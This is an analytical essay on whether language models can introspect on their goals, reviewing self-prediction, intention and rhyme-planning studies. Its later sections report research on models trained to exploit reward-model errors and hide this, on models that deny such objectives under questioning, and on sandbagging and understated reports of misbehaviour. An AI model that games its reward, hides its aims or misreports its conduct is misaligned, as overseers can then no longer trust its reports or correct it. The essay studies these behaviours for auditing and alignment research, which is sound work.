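Accuracy alone can't show which kind of process produces a model's answers. Suppose a model contained a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of its activations passed a threshold. The rule might detect tampering very reliably without representing the activations as the model's own states. To distinguish this rule from real self-monitoring, researchers would need a test on which the two give different answers, and ultimately evidence about how the model is organised inside.

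This is a demanding standard. *Can LLMs Introspect?* acknowledges theories, including Byrne's, on which people learn about their own minds without needing to inspect their own states, either by reasoning about the world or by the same kind of inference they apply to others. The paper criticizes claims that language models can inspect their own states.

### Whether evidence about goals needs either condition

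Suppose GPT-4o correctly predicts that Llama will recommend charging for software updates, but will recommend free updates if the charge is driving customers away, and a subscription if subscriptions earn more. These results would be good evidence that Llama's answers are aimed at increasing the company's income. The evidence would be no stronger if Llama had made the same predictions about itself, because the evidence is the pattern in Llama's answers, which is the same whoever predicts it.

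A model can therefore fail every test of privileged access and still have goals that an outsider can discover. Inferring goals from behaviour is an alternative to the four-step argument that doesn't rely on the model's knowledge of itself. But it gives a researcher no reason to ask the model itself. She could ask another model, or run Llama on the three versions of the prompt and see what it recommends.

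Having a goal doesn't require second-order representation either. A cat stalking a bird is trying to catch it, whether or not the cat can represent itself as trying. A report about a goal can also be useful without second-order representation. Suppose a model output "I am trying to make money" when, and only when, a money-seeking goal was shaping its answers. A researcher who knew this could use the report to detect the goal, even if a rule as simple as the threshold on activations produced the report. But she would first have to show that the report depends on the goal, and accurate predictions of outputs don't show that.

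Privileged access would be most useful for goals that haven't yet affected behaviour. A manager who has secretly decided to sell her company can disclose a plan that nobody could infer from her conduct so far. A model's reports might also disclose such a goal if they contained information that its past behaviour doesn't reveal. In the experiments where models had an advantage in answering or explaining, the information concerned things like the next animal in a list or the details that affected a diagnosis. The details that affected a diagnosis are the closest of these to a reason for acting, and the advantage there was at most 4.3 points.

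## What kind of state an accurate forecast reveals, and when it is held

A model could predict its own outputs accurately, using information about its own states that an equally informed outsider couldn't use, and still not reveal a present goal. The information might concern the output and not the goal behind it, or the goal might not exist yet when the model makes the prediction.

### Computing the answer and reading a property off it

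Binder and colleagues illustrate self-simulation with the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount". The model has to give the second character of the response it would produce. On their account, a middle layer computes the continuation, "Fuji", and a few layers later the model picks out the second character, "u", which it outputs. Both steps happen while the model computes a single token, so "Fuji" never appears in the text.

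This is speculation, and Binder and colleagues didn't look inside a model to check it. But it would explain the failures on long outputs. It might also explain GPT-3.5's poor results, because a weaker model may struggle to carry out two steps internally. Since the better forecasts matched the spread of a model's answers, the model may be simulating several possible answers with their probabilities.

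The forecast "u" is correct, but it doesn't show why the model would write "Fuji" and not "Everest". If the model is simulating itself, the forecast "wealth-seeking" in the software update case only describes the option, just as "u" only describes the word. It seems more revealing because "wealth-seeking" sounds like a motive.

Self-simulation doesn't rule out a goal either. Binder and colleagues suppose that a model simulating its answer uses the same internal mechanisms that normally produce it. If a preference for money normally leads the model to pick A, the simulation would activate that preference during the forecast, but the forecast would still contain only the result. Similarly, a person who imagines a call from a rude customer may become angry and say "I would hang up", but she could also say it calmly because her employer tells staff to hang up on rude callers.

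### Four systems with the same score

Four hypothetical systems answer 100 questions about running a company. Each question has a more profitable option and a less profitable one, and in 20 of the questions the more profitable option is illegal. All four systems choose the more profitable option in the 80 lawful cases and refuse it in the other 20. In a separate context, each system forecasts whether it would choose the more profitable option in each case, and all of the forecasts are correct.

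When someone asks the reciter about its behaviour, it repeats a self-description that training left in its weights, something like "I take the profitable option unless it is illegal." The description doesn't influence its choices. It gives the advice that was most common in its training text, where business advisers mostly recommended whatever was profitable and legal.

The simulator also chooses by giving the most common advice. To forecast its choice, it internally computes what it would advise and checks whether that is the more profitable option.

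The seeker has a standing preference for wealth. It estimates what each lawful option would earn and chooses the one that would earn the most, even if no adviser in its training text recommended that option. When it makes a forecast, it runs the same comparison on the quoted question and reports the option with the highest estimate.

The planner has already adopted a plan. It has been managing this company for weeks, and software adds its private notes to each of its contexts. The notes record its decision to raise the company's income by every lawful means this year. Since then, the planner has ordered a billing system and turned down a contract that promised free updates. It forecasts by checking what the plan requires.

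| System | Where the forecast comes from | Where the choice comes from | Correct forecasts | What the forecast reveals, if one knows its source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciter | A stored self-description | Common advice | 100 of 100 | What the description contains |
| Simulator | An answer computed internally | Common advice | 100 of 100 | Which answer it would give |
| Seeker | A comparison of earnings | The same comparison | 100 of 100 | A preference for wealth |
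| Planner | Its plan | Its plan | 100 of 100 | A commitment it has already made |

Always guessing "yes" would be right 80 times, so every system beats that baseline by 20 points. We also assume that no outsider has the stored description, the internal computations or the notes, so the access premise holds for all four. Only the seeker and the planner are trying to make money, and only the planner has an intention to do so.

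An observer who sees only the scores can't tell which system she is dealing with. Each system was certain to get this score, so the score leaves the odds between any two of them where they were:

P(seeker | score) / P(simulator | score) = P(seeker) / P(simulator).

If she thought beforehand that a simulator was three times as likely as a seeker, she should still think so after seeing the score, though the score does rule out a system that guesses.

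Asking for more forecasts of the same kind wouldn't help much. Fine-tuning that changed the reciter's choices might leave its self-description out of date, and its forecasts would then start to be wrong. After such a change, GPT-4o's forecasts were right only about a third of the time, but they matched its new behaviour more often than its old, which is some evidence that it wasn't just reciting. But a simulator's or a seeker's forecasts would also have followed the change. The seeker and the simulator would choose differently on a question where the usual advice loses money, yet each would correctly forecast its own choice. The observer would learn about their goals from the choices, which she could have examined without asking for forecasts.

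### What "suppose you were asked" asks about

A question that begins "suppose you were asked" is about whether the model's output would have a certain property if it received that prompt. A correct answer is evidence of a disposition that the model has now. The time premise is therefore true of dispositions, but the four-step argument works only if it is also true of goals.

A statement about what someone would do in a given situation can be true because of a desire they already have or because of one they would acquire in that situation. A thirsty woman would buy water if she passed a shop, because she already wants water. A man who isn't homesick now would book a flight home if he spent a winter in Oslo, because he would become homesick there. Both could forecast their behaviour correctly, but only the woman's forecast reflects a desire she has when she makes it.

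The prompt about software updates might give the model an opportunity to act on a preference for money that it already has, or it might supply that preference by casting the model as adviser to a business that presumably wants to earn more. In both cases, the model would pick A, and "yes" would be the right forecast.

A disposition to pick A also falls well short of a goal. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for both internal representations and dispositions to act in a system that might have beliefs, desires and intentions. A disposition that disappears when someone rewords the question is a poor candidate for a desire. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) mention a similar worry about beliefs, which is that models' outputs are unstable across prompts.

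*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reproduces a list of eight marks of desire that the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever use. A system has a desire if it shows enough of them. Someone who desires an outcome tends to do whatever she believes will bring it about, notice relevant information, think the outcome good, and be pleased when it seems to have happened. A model that wanted the company to get richer might ask for sales figures missing from the prompt, or point out a cheaper supplier when asked about something else. A forecast about one choice between A and B covers a single instance of the first mark.

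Some philosophers would require still more. Millière and Buckner report that Patrick Butlin distinguishes being an agent from having desires. A system is an agent if it can learn to select actions that help it reach a goal over several steps. To have desires, it must also use its goals in practical reasoning and have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Most agents built on language models get their goals from their designers, so they don't have desires in this sense. But this standard is demanding if we only want to know what a system is trying to do. A soldier ordered to capture a bridge has the goal of capturing it, even though he didn't choose that goal, and a model that follows an instruction to raise revenue can have a goal in the same sense.

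### What "present" means for a language model

That instruction applies only in the conversation that contains it. The weights persist from one conversation to the next, and a company can run thousands of conversations at once on copies of them. Friedman and Duede therefore treat the weights and the context as separate variables when studying a model's behaviour.

A model could therefore have a present goal in at least three senses. Its weights might dispose it to seek money whenever it gets the chance, a disposition it would have even when nobody was using it. Its activations might represent the goal and steer its current output. Or the goal might be written in the text it is working from, as it is in the planner's notes. If someone deleted those notes, the planner would lose its plan even though its weights were unchanged.

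Binder and colleagues' models forecast and choose in separate contexts, so the match between forecast and choice must come from what those contexts share, namely the weights and the wording of the quoted prompt. The match is therefore evidence of a standing disposition. It can't show that a goal was active during the forecast, because the reciter would match equally well without one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that models have some ability to recall earlier internal representations, but a model can do this only within one context.

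A defender of the four-step argument can reply that human intentions are mostly dispositional too. A woman who intends to retire at sixty still has that intention when she is asleep or thinking about something else. If she can have an intention while it is inactive, a model's goal might be present in its weights in the same way.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a present goal has to be an active one, but it doesn't make every standing disposition a standing intention. The woman's intention already gives her reason to pay into a pension and to refuse a mortgage that runs until she is seventy, and she will take it into account when she wakes up. The man's disposition to be homesick in Oslo gives him no such reason to check the price of flights. If a model's weights contained a standing goal of making money, we would expect it to affect many kinds of task, including some that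 never mention profit. If the model sought money only when a prompt made it a business adviser, it would be more like the man. A correct forecast about the software prompt is compatible with either possibility.

### Williams's criteria for an intention

The seeker has a goal but hasn't committed to any course of action. In the preprint *Intention-like representations in language models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams asks whether anything inside a model resembles the additional state that the planner has. He explains the paper in *#26 Iwan Williams*, an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast.

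Williams's first criterion separates intentions from beliefs. A belief that there is beer in the fridge is supposed to fit the facts, so someone who finds the fridge empty should drop it. An intention to put beer in the fridge has what Williams calls a directive function, meaning that it is supposed to result in the fridge containing beer. Likewise, a model's credence that the next line will end in "rabbit" is a degree of confidence that should match what happens, while an intention to end the line in "rabbit" should make it end that way.

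Two further criteria, commitment to one option and a role in planning, come largely from Bratman's account. The remaining two are that intentions can concern the distant future and can be abstract. For example, someone can intend to find a well-paid job without having a particular one in mind.

Williams tests two kinds of internal representation that other researchers had found. One is the function vector, a pattern of activity that represents a task. If a prompt lists "rich, poor, young, old, big, small" and then "up", a model continues with "down", and a function vector for opposites helps produce that answer. When researchers inserted this vector while a model was processing only the word "common", the model answered "rare".

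The other kind is the output feature, a representation that makes a certain output more likely. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active before Claude wrote any of the second line, and it influenced both the last word and the words leading up to it. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar et al. (2026) later produced similar effects in models with as few as one billion weights. They could change the second line's rhyme and the words before it by altering activations at the end of the first line.

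Williams finds good evidence of abstraction and planning, and some evidence of a directive function. According to Friedman and Duede's summary of the paper, the representations can concern text at least ten tokens ahead, which is still far shorter than the range of a person's long-term plans. The evidence is weakest for commitment. When "rabbit" was active, so were features for other rhymes, such as "habit", and they also seemed to influence the line. Because the software picks words partly at random, the model might end the line with "rabbit" only seven times out of ten.

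Friedman and Duede doubt that this counts against commitment. People often carry out one plan in a way that keeps a second available, so the second influences what they do. But a person with a fallback usually knows which plan she is following. A model whose competing features differ in strength might only be leaning one way.

Good calibration is therefore poor evidence of intention. Someone who has decided to order soup doesn't put her chance of ordering it at 70%, unless she thinks the kitchen may run out. A model that correctly gives its own answer a 70% chance has predicted a tendency, and it may not have settled on any answer. It might have a settled plan that the random sampling of words sometimes disrupts, but the forecast wouldn't show that such a plan existed.

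Williams also raises a complication about directive function that matters for self-prediction. A model processes the whole prompt before it starts to write. A representation that is active during that stage isn't yet producing text, so its role may be closer to describing than to directing. The same representation could take on a directive role once the model starts writing.

In the Mount Fuji example, the model's representation of "Fuji" leads it to write "Fuji" when it completes the sentence and "u" when it forecasts. If self-simulation works as Binder and colleagues suggest, the representation gives the model information about the output "Fuji" during the forecast without causing the model to write it. Someone who regards the representation as an intention when the model completes the sentence would then have reason to regard it as closer to a belief when the model forecasts. So a forecast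 could draw on the same state that guides the real answer without the model having the intention while it forecasts.

Williams notes a further difficulty, that a representation may affect what a model writes without having the function of directing it. A heart does many things, but its function is to pump blood, arguably because that is why hearts evolved. In pre-training, a model predicts text that people have written, so its representations may have developed because they helped it to predict. Any effect they have on the text it writes would then be a by-product. Training in which the model writes its own answers could give them the function of directing what it writes.

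Philosophers disagree about whether models have intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models can't plausibly have the kinds of intentions that would give their outputs literal meaning. Iwan Williams and five colleagues argue that some generative models may have the intentions that artistic authorship requires, according to an abstract on his PhilPeople profile. Even on the favourable view, the evidence comes from altering and tracing internal states, as in the rabbit experiment, which didn't require asking Claude for a forecast.

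### The model's goal or the character's

Another question is whether the goal belongs to the model or to the character it is writing as. With the same weights, a model can write as a ruthless executive who charges for software updates in one conversation and as a consumer advocate who demands that they be free in the next.

On one view, these goals belong to the characters. Models learn from text written by people with many different aims, and it is easier to predict what a writer will say next if one knows what she is trying to do. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that a model can infer and represent properties of an agent likely to have written the text so far. These representations influence what the model writes in the same way that people's communicative intentions influence what they say. Given the software prompt, the model would represent an adviser who cares about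 revenue and write what such an adviser would write. Similarly, a novelist who does not care about money can write a miser's lines and correctly predict that he will refuse to lend his brother money.

This view explains why a goal can appear and disappear with a change of prompt. A model usually answers questions about itself as a helpful assistant, but when given the software prompt directly, it may answer as a business adviser. Its forecast of "yes" could then be the assistant's correct prediction about the adviser, whose goal the assistant might not share.

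On the other view, the goal belongs to the model, because the model alone produces the output and the representation of the adviser's aims is one of its own states. We attribute the miser's greed to him and not to the novelist because she has her own aims, such as finishing the book, that explain why she writes about him. A model may have no such separate aims. If it manages a company's accounts while playing a greedy adviser, the customers really pay, and the money-seeking state inside the model explains why they were charged.

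A system's training objective is not a complete account of what the system does, so the objection to this view that a model is only predicting text is weak. Millière and Buckner call confusing the two the "redescription fallacy". Later training also optimises models for things other than prediction, and it usually gives them one default character. If that character shows a trait in nearly every conversation, there is good reason to attribute the trait to the model itself.

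Cappelen and Dever, as summarised by Millière and Buckner, argue more broadly for attributing mental states to the model. They say that we reliably recognise when someone is answering a question, and that by the same standard, language models answer questions. Answering makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions, so they conclude that we are justified in attributing those as well. But this argument supports, at most, an intention to answer the question. The reciter, the simulator, the seeker and the planner all answer questions, even though two of them aren't trying to make money.

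The two views may differ less than they seem to. Both allow that a state inside the model steers the output and that a prompt can produce that state. How widely the goal appears across roles matters more than whether it belongs to the model or to a role. A preference for money that persisted whether the model wrote as an executive, a nurse or a children's author would be hard to attribute to any one role. If the preference appeared only when the model wrote as the executive, it would last only as long as that role, but the model could still forecast it correctly in a conversation where it wasn't playing the executive.

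## Models that report, or deny, aims they were trained to have

When an ordinary model describes its goals, researchers have nothing to check the description against. Some therefore train a tendency into a model and then ask the model about it. They know which behaviour they rewarded, so they can check whether the model's report matches it. They still have to work out whether the training produced a goal or only a habit.

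### Risky bets, insecure code and a word game

Much of the later work builds on *Tell me about yourself*, which Jan Betley and colleagues published in January 2025. They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing the behaviour. One of their questions, quoted in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked about the model's predisposition when deciding between two lotteries. A model trained to make risky choices answered "Risk-seeking". Its context contained none of its earlier choices, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from them.

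In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of Betley and colleagues' tasks on openly available models. One model learned to prefer gambles, such as a 50% chance of a large reward, to smaller certain rewards. Another learned to write code with security flaws. A third learned to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get a person to say a secret word, such as "ring", without using the word or letting the person guess it.

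The researchers did this with adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The table shows how often the models' answers matched the trained behaviour, for a large adapter covering every layer and a minimal one in a single layer.

| Task | Example of a question | Large adapter | Minimal adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 100% | 100% |
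| Insecure code | Do you write secure or insecure code? | 82% | 85% |
| Make Me Say ("ring") | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 72% | 66% |
| Make Me Say ("spring") | The same | 68% | 56% |

Bozoukov and colleagues give no scores for the models before training, and a model that had always called itself risk-seeking would also have scored 100%. Another of their experiments partly addresses this problem by using steering vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that researchers add to a layer's activations to push the model's outputs in some direction. A single vector per task produced nearly the same self-descriptions as the adapter. Vectors from the wrong task produced scores of only about 10% for risk and 20% for code, so the self-descriptions depended on what the model had learned.

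*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* interprets an earlier result of this kind, by Wang and colleagues, as suggesting that models know their own tendencies partly by introspection. But a push towards risk could also change the bets and the self-description separately, without the model using any information about itself. The question "Do you prefer risk or safety?" closely resembles a bet, and a model that has learned to pick risky options might pick the word "risk" for the same reason. Asking the model about other people would help to test this. If it also called a cautious accountant risk-seeking, its answer about itself would be little evidence of introspection.

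A true report may also describe a pattern in the model's choices rather than an aim. Suppose one model takes a gamble because it aims for the bigger prize, and another takes it because it favours uncertainty. Both could accurately describe themselves as risk-seeking, but that description wouldn't show why either took the gamble. A researcher could distinguish them by offering the bigger prize with certainty, which the first model would accept and the second would turn down for another gamble.

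Make Me Say comes closer to testing an aim, because a player has to keep adjusting to what the other person says. The question is also about what the model wants. However, a model trained on conversations that keep returning to rings might pick "ring" from any list. One could check this by asking the model which word it wants the user to avoid.

Self-descriptions can also change back. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* studied models that had become broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning. These models described themselves as more harmful, then as less harmful after further training corrected their behaviour. The effect was strong in models fine-tuned on trivia and weaker in those fine-tuned on code. The models were therefore not just repeating a fixed self-description, although each round of training might have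 changed the self-description along with the behaviour.

### Preferences with random weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models for numbers instead of a single word. They took 100 characters and gave each of them one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for instance, was buying a flat. His options always differed in the same five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. He chose the option with the higher score,

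score(*o*) = *w*₁*o*₁ + *w*₂*o*₂ + … + *w*₅*o*₅,

where *w*₁ is the weight of the first attribute and *o*₁ is how much of it option *o* has. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and quietness a weight of −40. A flat that rates 0.9 for height and 0.5 for quietness gets 72 − 20 = 52 points. It beats a flat that rates 0.4 and 0.1, which gets 32 − 4 = 28, if the two are otherwise alike.

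The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. Each model then made 5,000 new choices, from which the researchers estimated the weights it was actually using. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In separate contexts, the researchers asked each model how heavily it was weighing each attribute. They then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half.

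| Correlation between reported weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, reporting on the fine-tuned model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Fine-tuned model, before practice | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuned model, after practice | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights the model used for new characters, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Weights the model used for new characters, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

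The first row rules out common sense as an explanation for the next two, because nobody could guess that Macbeth dislikes quiet flats. Common sense could still explain the last two rows, where the models used whatever weights they thought suited a character, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. An outsider might guess many of those weights. But the improvement with practice shows that the training helped with more than the weights instilled by fine-tuning.

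Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models were introspecting. Fine-tuning on the choices might also have given the models a disposition to report the weights correctly, even though the weights never appeared in the training data. For example, a reader who sees Macbeth choose one high-ceilinged flat after another learns that he likes high ceilings, and can use that fact both to predict his next purchase and to describe his taste. To find out whether a model is retrieving a stored fact like this or monitoring its decision as it happens, researchers could use steering, or another method that doesn't involve further fine-tuning, to change the weights it applies when choosing, and see whether its reports change too.

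The reports are still more informative about goals than a forecast of a single choice would be. If a model correctly reports caring about ceiling height, the report shows which change to a flat would alter its decision. But these are the preferences of a character, Macbeth, and the same model has 99 other sets for other characters, so none of them need be the model's own.

### A model that denies its objective

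In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. This purpose was meant to link many behaviours. The researchers made up 52 reward-model errors. One of them, quoted in *Diff Mining* (2026), is that reward models rate recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even when this is completely inappropriate.

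Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B in three stages. They trained it first on invented documents describing the errors, then to give answers that a reward model with those errors would score highly, and finally to resist questions about what it was doing. They left five errors out of the second stage, yet that stage made the model exploit those five more often too. This suggests that the model had learned something more general than a list of habits, which makes it a better candidate for having a goal than a model that prefers gambles.

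Another AI system, Claude, then questioned the model for several turns. Before the last stage, Claude easily got the model to talk about the errors. Afterwards the model almost never confessed, even when Claude knew the errors in advance or wrote the opening words of the model's answer. Anyone relying on the model's self-reports would have concluded that the objective had disappeared, but the model went on exploiting the errors as much as before.

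Sheshadri and colleagues treat the earlier confessions as proof that the model knew its objective. One of their examples is less clear. When a user asked why the model gave a probability both as a percentage and as odds, it attributed this to a bias in the reward models used to train AI systems and denied having any internal rule. In Anscombe's terms, it gave a cause rather than its reason for acting. Claude could also extract such statements after the first stage, when the model had been trained only on the documents, so the model may have been repeating what they said about AI systems in general.

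Marks and colleagues also tried to get around the assistant's denials by having their model write as someone else. It revealed something about the errors in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's next message, and in 11.4% when it completed a third-person text about an assistant with strange habits. So the model could still access the information in other roles, at least occasionally. Neither method worked on Sheshadri and colleagues' model after its last stage of training.

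### Why a denial may be false

After the last stage, Sheshadri and colleagues' model explained the odds as "a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful". This report could be false for several reasons. The model might have no usable information about why it gives odds. It might have learned to describe itself flatteringly whatever its goals are. Or it might be denying the objective to protect it.

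Ignorance is hard to reconcile with what the model produced before the last stage, unless that stage made the information unusable. The other two explanations are hard to tell apart because one of the 52 invented errors is that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting flaws in training. A model would deny everything whether it was trying to score well or had merely learned to deny. To test this, a researcher could tell the model that the reward model now gives higher scores to confessions. The model should start to confess if it was denying the objective strategically, but keep denying it if its self-description is fixed.

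Ordinary models also make false denials. In tests for misuse under pressure, Blandfort and Pawar found that models' direct reports understated how often they misbehaved by 42 percentage points on average, and did not correlate with how the rate varied between situations. When the models were asked which of two situations was more likely to lead to misbehaviour, the correlation rose to 0.21. The models therefore had some relevant information that was missing from their direct reports. But it needn't have been information about themselves, since questions about AI agents in general gave a slightly higher correlation of 0.26. A learned habit of describing themselves favourably would explain this pattern without any hidden aim.

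Researchers can rule out ignorance as the reason for a denial by putting the objective in the model's context. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), the model receives a hidden objective in the instructions at the start of the conversation, along with an order to keep it confidential. But a confession would be less informative than in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, because the model could produce it by repeating its instructions. It wouldn't show that a model can report an aim it acquired in training.

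### Stated intentions and actual conduct

Psychologists often predict what people will do by asking what they intend. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues tried this with 11 models in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026). One questionnaire item was "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully." The models then played the game. They also answered other questionnaires before tasks on sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias.

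When a questionnaire and its task were in the same conversation, the correlation between answers and behavior averaged 0.40 across the first three tasks, about as high as in people. For the intention questions alone, it was 0.47 on sycophancy and 0.22 on the card game. The models differed widely: Claude 4.5 Haiku averaged 0.75 across the tasks, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged −0.53, so its stated attitudes and intentions tended to predict the opposite of its behavior. On implicit bias, the correlation for all the models together was −0.59, meaning that the more firmly a model stated that it intended to avoid stereotypes, the more its answers tended to follow them.

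Kocielnik and colleagues then put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. The link disappeared for sycophancy and remained only for behaviour that depended little on the immediate prompt. They also noticed that models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it. Much of the agreement within a conversation may therefore be self-fulfilling. If so, it isn't evidence that the model had the intention before anyone asked.

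A second study by the same group, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a model's reports and behavior depend on the same internal states. The researchers steered four models with seven to eight billion weights as they answered questionnaires about risk and played two games in which continuing could win more or lose everything. Vectors derived from descriptions of people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but never clearly changed play in the games. Those derived from the model's own choices changed play in all 16 tests but only weakly affected the questionnaire answers.

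The researchers could also combine the two kinds of vector to make a model describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks, or the reverse. Between 69% and 89% of the combinations designed to do this worked, depending on the model.

These results seem to conflict with those of Bozoukov and colleagues, who found that a vector learned from risky choices also made a model call itself risk-seeking. The vectors may have differed in how general they were. A vector derived from choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other, so it may have encoded something like "turn over more cards" rather than a taste for risk. Fine-tuning on bets described in words could affect a model more broadly. Even if a self-report has matched a model's behaviour before, it may not match after something changes one of them.

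### Training models to report what they have learned

Practice improved the reports in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, but only for one kind of decision. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models to report any behaviour that fine-tuning had given them. They made hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling. Then they trained a single adapter that made each version describe its own behaviour when attached to it. Memorising one description would not have worked, because the correct answer depended on which version the adapter was attached to.

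They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess it. An AI investigator with access to the adapter and ten guesses per model identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best method. When the researchers questioned the models directly with the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 described their behaviour correctly at least once. Since four models share each behaviour, the adapter must have worked on some model for at least 13 of the 14 behaviours.

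The adapter may be bringing out information the models already had. A minimal version in a single layer, which seems too small to store descriptions of so many behaviours, still achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance. This would support the idea that a model can have usable information about a behaviour it denies. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim that the models are introspecting in Binder and colleagues' sense.

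False reports are a serious problem, because models with the adapter often claim behaviours they don't have. Shenoy and colleagues tested it on two models trained to sandbag, which means to perform below their ability on purpose. These models claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, but so did other models in 15.8% of theirs. If one model in ten sandbags, a single such claim raises the probability that the model in question does so from 10% to only about 19%:

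0.1 × 0.330 / (0.1 × 0.330 + 0.9 × 0.158) ≈ 0.19.

A forum post from August 2026, *who does the confessing and will they confess to anything*, reports small experiments with the released adapter. Models made false confessions almost every time when their answers were started for them with misleading text. Steering a model towards the role of a spy, without the adapter, revealed trained behaviours about as often as the adapter did. The adapter may therefore work partly by changing which character the model writes as. A more talkative character might reveal more true things and also invent more. Measuring how much it does of each would require a comparison with models that lack the trained behaviour.

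Shenoy and colleagues also attached the adapter to the model that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained to exploit reward models. Across 100 questions, its answers reported 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter. One of the 16 was a behaviour it had never been directly trained to perform. But none of its answers described it as trying to get high scores from reward models.

The adapter was trained on descriptions of single behaviours, so it had not learned to state a purpose shared by many of them. Some of the AuditBench behaviours are themselves purposes, such as subtly furthering Russia's geopolitical interests, so the method isn't limited to surface habits. A fairer test of whether the method extends to hidden goals would train the adapter on models that each have behaviours serving a common purpose, then apply it to a model whose purpose was not in the training data.

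## Whether a model can tell an output it planned from one it did not

A model's preference for risk or habit of exploiting reward models can last through thousands of conversations. A plan to write a particular word is much narrower, and researchers can look for it inside the model just before the word appears. They can then check whether the model's reports about what it meant to write depend on that plan.

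### A rhyme chosen before the line

The clearest evidence of such plans comes from verse. As described earlier, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that Claude had a feature for "rabbit" active before it began the line that ended with that word. When they suppressed this feature, Claude ended the line with "habit", which also rhymes with "grab it". When they also added a feature for "green", Claude wrote a line that made sense and ended with "green", but no longer rhymed.

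The added feature changed the earlier words in the line so that they led up to "green". If it had simply made "green" more likely everywhere, the word might have appeared too early or in a sentence where it didn't fit. This is good evidence of a directive state in Williams's sense, since the line changed to fit the state. It is weaker evidence of a goal, because a system with a goal also tries another way of reaching it when the first is blocked. Researchers could test for this by forcing an awkward word into the middle of the line and seeing whether Claude still ended on "rabbit".

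The plan in the rhyme experiments covers one line of verse, or about ten tokens, so these experiments give no evidence about goals that would have to last several paragraphs.

Later studies disagree about how common this planning is. Maar et al. divide it into forward planning, in which the model represents the rhyme by the end of the first line, and backward planning, in which the words leading up to the rhyme prepare for it. They also look for this pattern when models answer questions, where a model that is going to answer "elephant" has to write "an" before it, not "a". They report evidence of planning in 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion weights.

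*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found less evidence of planning in the Qwen-3 family. Altering the rhyme features changed the rhyme only in the larger models (8 to 14 billion weights), and there was little sign of strong backward planning. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), researchers trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the second rhyme from a model's activations. If a model picks its rhyme at the line break, a probe reading the activations there should do better than probes reading those at the next few tokens. Within the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model showed a clear difference.

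These results may be compatible, because a small model might be able to follow a plan that it rarely forms unaided. Adding a rhyme to a model's activations shows that the model can write towards it, while a probe shows whether the model normally represents a rhyme at that point.

### Asking a model whether it meant a word

In the rhyme experiments, researchers never asked the model what it was planning. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which the model was asked, but only after the word had appeared. The experiment uses prefilling, in which someone else writes part of the model's answer and the model continues from there.

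1. The prompt gives a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asks which word the model thinks about when it reads it.
2. Lindsey fills in the answer himself with a random word, such as "bread".
3. The next message asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model usually answers that it was an accident.
4. Lindsey repeats the exchange, but this time he adds a vector for "bread" to the model's activations while it processes the sentence about the clock. The model now answers more often that it meant to say "bread".

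To make the vector, he recorded the model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average of its activations for 100 other words. The model was about to write about bread at that point, so the vector might be mistaken for a plan to do so.

Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words, and had another model judge whether each answer disowned the word. In Claude Opus 4.1, adding the vector for a different word did not have the same effect, so the change wasn't just due to interference. Adding the "bread" vector after the prefilled word, while the model processed the question about it, did not have the effect either. He also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence about the clock, in case the vector had overwritten it.

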